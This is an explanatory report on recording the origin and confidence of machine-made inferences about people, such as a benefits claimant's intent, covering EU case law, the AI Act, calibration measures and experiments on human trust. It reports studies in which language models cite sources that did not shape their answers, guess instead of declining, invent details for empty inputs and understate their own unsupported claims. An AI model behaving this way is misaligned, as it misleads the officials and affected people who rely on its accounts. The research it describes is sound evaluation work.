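An origin label stored in a separate field is easily lost when someone copies the text. An official who pastes "claimant deliberately withheld income" into an email, for example, does not copy the label with it. It would be safer to put the origin in the sentence itself: "A program estimated a 60% probability that the claimant left out the £300 deliberately."

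Tags on individual entries may be lost in a summary. If someone condenses ten entries into a paragraph, one sentence may combine a payroll figure with a guess about motive. A tag on the whole paragraph would be accurate, but the reader could no longer tell which part of that sentence the machine had inferred.

A label is also lost when the receiving system has no field for it. A database with a single yes-or-no field for fraud will store "yes" and drop the 60% confidence, the sources and the author. Similarly, the Dutch compensation office learned only whether a parent had a mark for intent. Because labels can be lost, an entry without one may mean that no machine was involved or that the label is missing. The safest default is for the receiving office to record the origin as unknown rather than assume that a human wrote the entry.

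A record can also look complete but be misleading, because the documents a language model cites may not be the ones that shaped its answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tested this by removing documents one at a time and checking whether the output changed. In its worked example, a small model received ten documents and correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. But by the paper's measure, one of those two had only a weak influence on the output, while seven documents the model had not cited had a strong influence.

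This is a single example, and its method has limits. The model could cite at most two documents, so it could not acknowledge all seven. The test compared the wording of the answers, not their meaning. A document usually counted as influential if it scored at or above the median, so at least half would usually pass. The average score was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, which suggests that removing almost any document made the model rephrase its answer.

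Faizan and Alharthi turned off the removal test for their main run of 7,405 questions because it would have taken about ten times as much computing. The model's average citation score in that run was 72%, but only 54% of its answers were correct, so good citations don't guarantee correct answers.

The example shows what a citation check can miss, but not how often it does. An agency could apply the same test to a disputed case by rerunning the program without the claimant's old sanction. If the judgement changed from "deliberate" to "unknown", the sanction belongs in the record, even if the program didn't cite it. If the judgement stayed the same, the sanction may still have had some effect, because a small shift in probability doesn't always change the wording.

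### Facts and personal assessments in police law

Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's police data directive separates facts from personal assessments "as far as possible", but a model's output doesn't fit easily into either category. *The Law Enforcement Directive*, a paper on the directive's conceptual problems, lists the distinction between facts and opinions as one of three issues that make it unclear how the law should work in practice.

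It is more sensible to treat the case note's two figures as facts, along with the event that a program produced an estimate on 8 April, and to treat "deliberate" as an assessment. The directive's preamble supports this by analogy, since it says that the accuracy of a statement in court proceedings concerns whether someone made the statement, not whether it is true. One could argue instead that the note isn't a *personal* assessment, because no person made it, or that it is based on facts, because it comes from a payroll return and a declaration. But if that were enough to make it factual, nearly every model output would count as factual and the rule would have very little effect.

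Countries have put the rule into national law in different ways. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 largely repeats the wording. Section 73 of Germany's federal data protection act goes further. Under it, authorities should mark judgements that rest on personal assessments, where possible and appropriate, and it must be possible to find out which office holds the documents behind them. The second duty is very close to a provenance requirement. With such a rule, the Dutch compensation office would at least have known whom to ask, although it would still have needed a right to see the documents.

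Less is known about what police forces do in practice. *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation*, by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, examined Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia for the campaign group EDRi, mostly in 2023 and 2024. It found the directive's application "still highly fragmented". Article 7 was not one of its four topics, but people need to see their police files to check whether a guess is presented as a fact, and the report found that all five countries restricted this access too broadly. In some cases the law refused access to whole categories of data without any assessment of the individual request.

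Article 7's duty to tell recipients about errors seldom helps here, because a conclusion about motive is rarely proved incorrect. The directive also applies only to authorities dealing with crime. A benefits agency that reclaims money through an administrative process normally comes under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has no similar rule separating facts from assessments. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to mark AI outputs as guesses, but its *About this guidance* describes the advice as "not a statutory code".

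### What the EU's highest court has decided

Three rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union fill part of the gap. The first, in 2017, concerned Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his marked script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person as well as facts, so the benefits claimant in principle has a right to see the word "deliberately".

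Nowak could not use the right of correction to improve his answers or to replace the examiner's opinion with a better one. But the court said that a comment would be inaccurate if it failed to record what the examiner really thought. This could help the claimant. If the program estimated 60% and the file reads "deliberately withheld income", the file misstates the program's estimate. The claimant could ask the agency to restore the 60% without proving anything about the missing £300.

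Three years before *Nowak*, the same court had held that immigration officials' legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data. In both cases the court was reluctant to let data protection law be used to review whether a judgement was sound. Wachter and Mittelstadt thought the case law left people with too little protection, and two years after *Nowak* they proposed a right to reasonable inferences. They called an inference high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, is hard to verify and supports important decisions. An inference that someone is dishonest meets all of these criteria. The EU has not adopted the proposal as a general right, but the next two rulings move some way towards it.

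In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would be unable to find out how they had been scored, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

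Michigan's bankruptcy unit illustrated the same gap when staff passed on findings they could not check. Under *SCHUFA*, an office can't escape responsibility for an inference just because another office acts on it. But the ruling doesn't specify how heavily the second office must rely on the score for this to apply. An official who spends two minutes on a file and nearly always agrees with the program might be drawing strongly on it, or that review might count as meaningful human involvement.

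The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025 concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in terms an ordinary person could understand, of which personal data the system had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far the result would have changed with different data might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the secret against the customer's rights.

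The benefits agency could give such an explanation only if it had kept the inputs and the program version it used, so the right to an explanation depends on a record of origin. British courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but do not have to follow them, because both were decided after Britain left the EU.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems to be able to log events automatically, and the organisations using them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These systems include many that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or has to pay them back, as well as most credit scoring and some police uses. Kristen Mendyk, in Michigan, learned of her debt three years later, when logs kept for only six months would have been gone.

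The logs are mainly for spotting risks and monitoring how the system works. The Act sets minimum contents for logs only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must show the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The Act sets no such minimum for a benefits program, so a log could record that the program ran on 8 April without naming anyone who judged the claimant.

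The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. For many of these systems, a person subject to a significant adverse decision based on the output can also ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions made by that organisation, so if one office runs the program and another acts on its finding, as in Michigan, it is not obvious that the second office owes anyone an explanation under the Act.

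The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so the amendment may not formally delay it, but that right still depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

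The Act might not cover some of the software that caused the most harm, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Michigan's logic tree probably fits that description, and so does a Dutch rule that treats every debt above €3,000 as a sign of intent. The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions make no such distinction, so someone in the EU whom such a rule labelled dishonest would have to rely on those provisions and on the court's rulings.

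## How a confidence is produced and checked, and why motive is the hard case

The agency's records can show which documents led to the note about the missing £300, but not whether "60%" is a sensible figure. The figure in the rewritten note came from counting 2,000 closed cases. A language model that reads the whole file produces its figure in other ways, and the agency has to test any such figure against cases whose outcome it knows. It can do that for many kinds of judgement, but seldom for judgements about intent.

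### Four ways to get a probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token it might write next. An agency can ask the model whether an omission was deliberate or a mistake and read the probabilities of the two answers. Suppose the model gives 0.45 to "deliberate", 0.30 to "mistake" and the remaining 0.25 to other wording. Dividing 0.45 by 0.75, the total for the two answers, gives a confidence of 60% that the omission was deliberate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) explains that the usual training of a language model does not require this figure to match how often the answer is right. A model learns first to predict the next token and then to produce answers that people prefer.

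A model's answers usually vary a little from run to run, so the agency could also ask the same question 20 times. If 12 runs answer "deliberate", the agreement is 60%. This works even if the supplier keeps the token probabilities secret, but it costs 20 times as much. High agreement shows only that the model is consistent, and since every run reads the same two income figures, it may be consistently wrong. Disagreement between runs or between models is more informative. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that when three models were asked about a picture but given the same empty input, they described Saturn, Mars and the Moon respectively.

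The easiest method is to prompt the model for a confidence score. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls such scores "notoriously poorly calibrated". The score is more text generated by the model, and it can be precise without being based on anything. In another example from *MIRAGE*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced a count of ninety-eight people for a nonexistent photograph of a crowd.

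The agency could instead train a separate model on closed cases with known outcomes to estimate probabilities. General-purpose estimators called typed decision models became available in 2026. The user supplies a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. Researchers have tested two of them closely: Jev, which its maker TypeSafe offers only as an online service, and Laya, which anyone can download. Both models' makers say they trained them for calibration.

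### Two ways to score the figures

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares what a program stated with what happened. Someone sorts its judgements into groups with similar stated confidence and calculates:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of judgements, nₖ is the number in group k, aₖ is the share of that group that proved right and cₖ is the group's average stated confidence. The Brier score looks at each judgement separately:

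Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence stated for judgement i, and oᵢ is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a program makes 200 judgements:

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Gap between stated and actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 5 points |

Each group contains half the judgements, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.125. For the Brier score, the squared errors are:

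70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9² + 55 × 0.4² + 45 × 0.6² = 0.7 + 24.3 + 8.8 + 16.2 = 50

Dividing by 200 gives 0.25. Someone who said 50% every time would always miss by 0.5 and would also score 0.25, so by this measure the program's confidence figures are no better than answering 50% every time, even though 125 of its 200 judgements were right. The 30 mistakes it made at 90% account for almost half of the total.

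The expected Brier score is lowest, and so best, when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If a judgement has a 60% chance of being correct, a program that states 60% can expect a score of 0.24, and one that states 90% can expect 0.33. The ECE lacks this property, and it also depends on how someone groups the judgements. Some papers, including Brom's, add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

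A program can have a perfect ECE without distinguishing one person from another. In the benefits example, 20 of every 100 claimants the agency checks have deliberately concealed income, so a program that writes "20%" on every file is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.16, which is much better than the 0.25 it would get by writing "50%" every time, but only because deceit is fairly rare. A program that compares the income figures does better. It gives 60% to the 20 claimants with a mismatch and 10% to the other 80, of whom 8 are concealing income. These figures are also calibrated, and their Brier score is 0.12. The drop from 0.16 to 0.12 measures what the comparison contributes, so a supplier who quotes a Brier score should also give the score for stating the base rate every time.

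### Correcting the figures

If a program is overconfident in a regular way, the agency can correct it without retraining. The standard method, temperature scaling, converts each probability to odds and divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T, the temperature:

corrected log odds = log odds / T

A temperature above 1 makes the program less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. In the example with 200 judgements, a temperature of 2.6 turns 90% into 70% and 60% into 54%, close to the 70% and 55% that proved right. The Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.229. But always giving 62.5%, the overall share of right answers, would score 0.234, which is almost as good. Even after the correction, the program's confidence barely separates right judgements from wrong ones. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it leaves the order of the judgements unchanged.

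The method works well on token probabilities if the supplier doesn't round them. Jev rounds to two decimal places, and about three quarters of its answers in Brom's tests had a reported probability of 1.00. Adjusting the temperature can't change a probability of 1. The same problem arises when confidence is measured by agreement between runs and all 20 runs agree. In that case, an agency can use a table of past results instead. If 85% of earlier unanimous answers were right, it treats "20 out of 20" as 85%. A table also works for confidence expressed in words, but if the model gives "90%" for nearly every answer, nearly all the corrected figures will be the same too.

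Separately trained estimators may need correcting too. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested a version of Laya on 400 invented workplace cases, such as invoices and security alerts, with five questions about each. Its answers were right more often than it stated, by 21 percentage points on average. Fitting one temperature on half of the cases cut the ECE on the other half from 0.204 to 0.037. Nandakishore's rule for choosing a method, fixed in advance, picked isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a rising series of steps to past results. It fitted those results too closely and did worse than hoped on new cases.

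An agency must also fit the correction on cases that the program was not trained on. When Nandakishore deliberately broke this rule with a retrained copy of the model, the ECE on new cases rose from 0.024 to 0.087.

The number of closed cases limits the accuracy an agency can promise. Brom calculates that an agency with no prior view of a program's accuracy would need at least 58 checked cases without a single error to be 95% sure that the program is right more than 95% of the time. To be equally sure that it is right more than 99% of the time, the agency would need at least 298.

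### What tests of current models found

Brom's audit, published in October 2026, used 2,000 short requests to a voice assistant in English and 2,000 in Portuguese. Jev and several versions of Laya had to choose what the user wanted from five options. On the half of the requests that Brom kept for reporting results, Jev was right 96.2% of the time in English and 94.7% in Portuguese, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02 in both. Jev gave a probability of 1.00 to 780 of its English answers, of which 776 were right and four were wrong.

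Other tests of Jev gave less consistent results. According to Brom's review, Deußer and colleagues found it well calibrated on 37 datasets, while Sharma and colleagues found it consistently underconfident on invented cases that required applying written policies. The second task is probably closer to a benefits decision.

The audit also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence with a probability of 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the model and language. Perfect separation would score 1, and a program that gives everyone the base rate would score 0.5, the same as chance.

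A good average can hide large errors for some kinds of case. After temperature scaling, the multilingual version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 on the Portuguese requests overall, but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Small groups inflate the ECE, which explains part of the difference, though probably not most of it. A program calibrated on one kind of data can also be poorly calibrated on another. Brom used English requests to choose a confidence level above which Jev should be right at least 95% of the time. Above that level, Jev reached 95% accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional versions. Ordinary typing mistakes could also push its accuracy below 95%. A benefits agency should therefore expect a program tested on salaried employees to need new tests before anyone uses it on freelancers.

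One exploratory result shows how a program can be accurate for the wrong reason. Brom deleted the request from each of a harder set of questions and gave them to two versions of Laya that had been further trained on similar requests. They still chose the right answer 44% and 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, because they had learned which requests were common. Their entire advantage over Jev on the harder questions came from those they could get right without the request. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) runs a similar test on models that read images, using blank and unrelated pictures. A benefits agency could remove both income figures from a file and rerun its program. If the answer is still "deliberate", the program is describing claimants in general.

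### Guessing instead of declining

A program should be able to report when it lacks evidence. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models do this. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

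The rates varied widely in autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models that answer many questions correctly may still guess at many others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, since replaced by a newer version, answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. The net score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 22% wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore around two thirds. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly, about 59%, but only about 5% wrongly.

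These rates don't measure calibration, because the test counts wrong answers whether or not the model would have marked them as uncertain. They also come from questions whose answers somebody can look up. But they suggest that an agency should check whether its program ever returns "unknown", and that the choice of model makes a big difference.

### What counts as the right answer about intent

All of these tests need known correct answers. People can usually agree on what someone wanted from a voice assistant, but the claimant is the only person who may know why they left out £300. An agency normally has to rely on a confession, a court's ruling or another official's opinion as the correct answer.

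Each of these can be wrong, and each covers only some cases. People who confess may just be accepting a smaller penalty to end the matter. Courts hear both sides, but only in the few cases that somebody brings, and an acquittal may mean only that the proof was too weak. Officials' opinions cover far more cases, so an agency that wants thousands of examples will probably use those.

Suppose a program writes 100 notes, each giving 60% confidence that a claimant lied deliberately, and officials later uphold 60 of them. If 20 of those 60 claimants were honest and 5 of the 40 whom officials cleared had lied, only 45 lied deliberately. The program's confidence then matches the share of notes that officials upheld but overstates the rate of deceit by 15 points. If officials saw the 60% figure before deciding, the test is weaker still, because the figure could have influenced the decisions used to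 check it.

Michigan's records would have been especially poor for checking a program's confidence, because its fraud findings stood unless somebody protested, and many people never received the letters. A program that gave each of those findings a 90% probability of fraud would have looked calibrated if nine people in ten had failed to protest.

Nandakishore acknowledges a similar limit in the study of Laya. The test's makers produced the answer key by sampling another language model three times per question and averaging the results. In one case that model missed a duplicate invoice. A fresh sample from it agreed with the answer key only 73.5% of the time, while Laya agreed 76.7% of the time. The test's makers warn that a score much above 75% means a model has learned the quirks of the model that supplied the answers. Similarly, a program that agrees with a benefits office more often than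 the office's caseworkers agree with each other may have learned the office's habits.

Better training can't supply evidence that isn't in the file. Brom proves that no program can be right more often, on average, than the most probable answer given the information it receives. If 60% of claimants with a certain mismatch acted deliberately and the program receives only the mismatch, it can't be right about more than 60% of them, however many closed cases it was trained on. Brom reports such a limit on LIAR2, a collection of political statements that fact-checkers had graded for truth, where none of the amounts of training data tested brought Laya close enough to Jev's accuracy. Raising the limit requires new information, which for the claimant might be the date of the employer's bonus.

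An agency can improve its answer key with extra work. It could choose 200 mismatches at random, including ones it would normally drop, and have experienced staff interview the claimants and check their documents without seeing the program's output. Two people could judge each case separately. If they often disagree, the answer key can't prove much. The agency can also report a range. If officials may have misjudged up to 15 in every 100 cases, and the observed figure is 60%, the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

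### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Testing whether the evidence supports a claim about someone is easier than testing whether the claim is true. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tests for support with MirageBench, a benchmark of how much language models invent about their users. The researchers wrote or collected profiles of 150 fictional people and gave each model only three facts about each person, typically their job and a hobby or two. The model then did six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and identifying what stresses the person most.

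Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims by whether they restated a fact, extended it by one common-sense step, rested on a stereotype or had no basis. The researchers counted the last two categories as over-inference, which made up 35% to 49% of the claims from each of the 12 models. To check the sorting, a person classified 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels. The person's labels matched the model's 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

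| Task | Share of claims that went beyond the evidence |
|---|---|
| Describe the person's home | 58% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48% |
| Identify the main source of stress | 40% |
| Plan a weekend trip | 39% |
| Write a dating profile | 29% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27% |

The source of stress is the closest of these to a motive, since nobody can see it and the model has to infer it from a few facts. But none of the tasks asks why someone did something, and several practically require invention, such as writing a letter of recommendation for a stranger. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly to list what they could infer and link each item to its evidence, the same judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. A benefits program should therefore be asked for inferences with their evidence rather than a fluent summary of the claimant.

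The study also compared the models' ratings of their own claims with the outside judge's. Qwen3-8B, a small model, classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 49% that way. Kimi-K2.5 classed 58% of its claims as over-inference, more than the judge's 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them (a rank correlation of −0.60). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.90 to slightly above zero, so the pattern may not hold for others. Within a single model, self-checks were moderately good at picking out the worse outputs. An agency could use them to decide which notes to review first, but shouldn't choose a supplier by its model's reported confidence. These results fit earlier work that Sun and colleagues cite, including a 2025 paper by Chhikara that found language models systematically overconfident.

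In a small trial with two fictional people, the researchers let the models keep notes over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 19 inferred attributes per person to 125. Its early notes listed one user as having an "urban professional lifestyle", and this entry remained even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The researchers had instructed the models to preserve earlier notes, which made growth more likely, but no model withdrew an inference because later information contradicted it. Newer models than these 12 are now available and may do better.

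MirageBench measures whether the evidence supports a claim, so an unsupported claim that the user is single counts as over-inference even if it is true. This is a useful model for testing software that infers motives, because an examiner who can't find out whether the claimant lied can still establish that two income figures don't support the word "deliberately".

### Observations that nobody made

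Psychiatrists now use AI tools that listen to an appointment and draft the notes. In *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, Roth and Ayers (2026) object to how these tools fill in the mental status examination, the part of the note that describes how a patient looks, moves, speaks and thinks. A surgeon may say findings aloud during an examination, but a psychiatrist usually doesn't, because doing so could disturb the conversation. So the tool has to infer them, mostly from a transcript, which can show that a patient's thoughts wander but not whether the patient makes eye contact or smells of alcohol.

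Roth and Ayers describe a patient with worsening depression whose movements have slowed noticeably. The patient answers coherently, so the tool infers and writes "normal psychomotor activity". It then uses that inference to draft a treatment plan that fits a milder illness. The note double counts the inference by presenting it to the psychiatrist as an observation that seems to support the plan independently.

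Video would give the tool better evidence, but the entry would still be an inference in a section that readers have always taken for a doctor's own observation. Roth and Ayers propose recording which content the tool transcribed, which it inferred, and what it based each inference on. They argue from clinical experience and don't measure how often such errors occur or reach patients. Their article does show how the answers used to check a tool can become unreliable. If the psychiatrist signs the note, a later researcher may treat "normal psychomotor activity" as a doctor's observation and test the next tool against it.

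Software that infers emotions from faces depends on weak signals. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are not. Developers often check the software's answers against labels that viewers gave to pictures, so a calibrated score would predict how viewers would label a face, which may differ from what the person felt.

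Detecting deceit, as some security screening tries to do, is a partial exception because researchers can tell volunteers when to lie and so know the right answer. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of such experiments found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A program might do better in the laboratory, but volunteers who lie on instruction have little to lose, so the result may not carry over to a claimant who fears losing their income.

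### One claimant and a hundred notes

Even with a perfect answer key, calibration describes groups. It can't show which of the notes marked 60% are the right ones.

Two calibrated programs can also give the same person different probabilities. In the earlier example of 2,000 claimants, a program that looks only at the mismatch gives all 230 people with mismatched figures a 17% probability of having concealed income. The better program, which also uses employers' records of late reporting, gives 44% to those it flags and 6% to the other 162, of whom 10 had concealed income. Each of those 162 people therefore gets 17% from one program and 6% from the other, and both figures are correct for the groups they describe.

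The claimant can reasonably object that the agency chose the group. One response is to require calibration within many groups, such as those defined by occupation, employer and type of income. This would catch errors like Laya's with dates and times. But everyone belongs to many groups, and most combinations contain too few closed cases to test. A warehouse worker with two jobs, an April bonus and a recent change of payroll company may be the only one on file.

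Group figures are still of some use in judging individuals. A caseworker's hunch also comes from experience with other people, and usually nobody has checked how often it is right. But a group figure can't replace looking into the case. If the agency could learn the date of the bonus with one phone call, having a group figure is a poor reason not to call.

### How likely, and how well founded

A probability of 60% can rest on thousands of cases or on hardly any. American intelligence analysts report the probability and their confidence in its basis separately, as the ODNI directive requires. That confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analyst understands the subject. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies that set confidence levels put most weight on the quality of the sources, and some also considered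 the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the possibility of deception.

Suppose 12 of 20 similar closed cases were deliberate in one office and 1,200 of 2,000 in another. Both offices would write "60%". Allowing only for chance, the true rate in the second office is probably between 58% and 62%. In the first, it could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

The difference matters once new evidence arrives. The payslip, which is five times more probable if the mistake was honest than if it was deliberate, lowers the large office's probability of intent from 60% to about 23%. The small office would also calculate 23%, but because its starting point is uncertain, the answer could be anywhere from 11% to 42%.

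An office that merges the two into one score loses this information. A cautious official might lower 60% to 50% because the evidence is thin. The next reader can't tell whether 50% means that thousands of past cases split evenly or that nobody knows. More research into past cases would change little in the first situation but could change the estimate completely in the second. Lowering the figure also makes it unfit for later testing, because it is no longer an estimate of how often such claimants act deliberately.

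A large number of cases doesn't guarantee a sound basis, either. If the outcomes recorded for all 2,000 cases are earlier officials' opinions, the range of 58% to 62% is a precise estimate only of how often officials suspected deceit. Judgements about motive will often have a narrow statistical range but a weak basis.

The two statements should also be in separate sentences. The ODNI rule to that effect has a practical reason behind it, since questions from senior readers showed that they were confused when a single sentence contained both, as the National Intelligence University reports. The directive further asks analysts to name the causes of their uncertainty, to consider other explanations and, where appropriate, to say what would change their minds. Applied to the benefits file, the label might read:

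The claimant probably left out the £300 deliberately (60%). This estimate is weakly supported because it comes from earlier officials' decisions and nobody has asked the claimant. The employer may have reported a bonus early, or the claimant may have entered take-home pay. A March payslip could settle either point.

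## Whether readers use confidence and origin labels: the experiments

A note that puts the probability of deliberate concealment at 60%, based on weak evidence, protects the claimant only if it changes what the caseworker does. Experiments on such labels measure whether people trust the program more when its stated confidence is high, whether they follow fewer of its wrong answers, and whether their final decisions become more accurate. Well-placed trust does not guarantee better decisions, as an invented example shows.

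A confidence label helps only if the reader has a better way to decide the cases where the program's confidence is low. Suppose a program judges 100 files and gets 75 right. It has high confidence in 60 answers, of which 51 are right, and low confidence in the other 40, of which 24 are right. A caseworker uses the label as its designers hoped, following the program on the 60 and deciding the 40 alone. If the caseworker gets 22 of those 40 right, the total is 73 correct decisions, two fewer than following the program every time. If the caseworker can phone the claimants and gets 32 of the 40 right, the total is 83.

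### Trust that follows the score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how often people who shared each fact earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they made 40 predictions, and each time chose between their own prediction and a computer program's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the program was right about similar people.

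Workers who saw no confidence score switched to the program's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. Workers who saw the score switched more often when it was above 80%, but their final decisions were no more accurate than those of workers who didn't see it. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the program 75%, but the cases that were hard for the program were also hard for the workers, and in the easy cases the workers had mostly agreed with it already. Each version of the experiment had only nine workers, so it could have missed a small improvement.

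Half of the workers knew the person's marital status, and the researchers pointed out to them that the program did not. This made no clear difference to how much they trusted the program. But marital status is one more statistic, and a claimant's explanation on the phone could be far more informative.

A confidence score also can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones within the same confidence band. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives this as the reason confidence scores can calibrate trust without improving decisions.

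Language models usually give readers an explanation instead of a score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probability. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

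Steyvers and colleagues then had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They selected the responses in which this wording matched the model's probability, and participants judged the model's accuracy better from those. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they knew too little about the subjects to make use of the models' expressions of doubt. They had chosen the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

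Those models are now old, but newer evidence suggests that the problem remains. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that, typically, a model's confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. In its example, a model with a 25% error rate could cut it to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers. Even a caseworker who used a confidence label like this perfectly would have to reject many sound judgements to avoid most of the bad ones.

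### Doubt as a reason to check

Expressions of doubt can improve decisions when people have another way to check an answer. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer. Everyone could search the web. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and in another, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "It's unclear, but".

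The first-person wording raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. The impersonal wording raised it to 68%, which could be chance. People without AI did best, at 74%. An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 89% | 33% |
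| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83% | 48% |

The researchers added doubt to right and wrong answers at random, so it gave no information about which were right, and its likelihood ratio was 1. It seems to have helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

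Expressing doubt at random helps only when the program is often wrong. With the impersonal wording, it raised accuracy by about 15 points when the program was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the program was right, so on those figures it does more harm than good once the program is right more than about 57% of the time. With the first-person wording, the break-even point is about 74%. An agency with a more accurate program would need doubt that appears mainly on wrong answers.

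Two later experiments with more detailed labels had conflicting results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence made people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on the whole answer, on relations within it and on individual tokens. Marks on tokens led people to agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marks on relations did not change agreement, but people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, seemingly because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

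This is a risk for the rewritten benefits note, which lists the sources, the process and the number of closed cases. A caseworker who sees that much detail may conclude that somebody has already done the checking. The most useful line is probably "Nobody has yet asked the claimant about the difference", because it shows the caseworker a check that still needs to be done.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

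In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs, choosing from three options each time. After a first guess, participants saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

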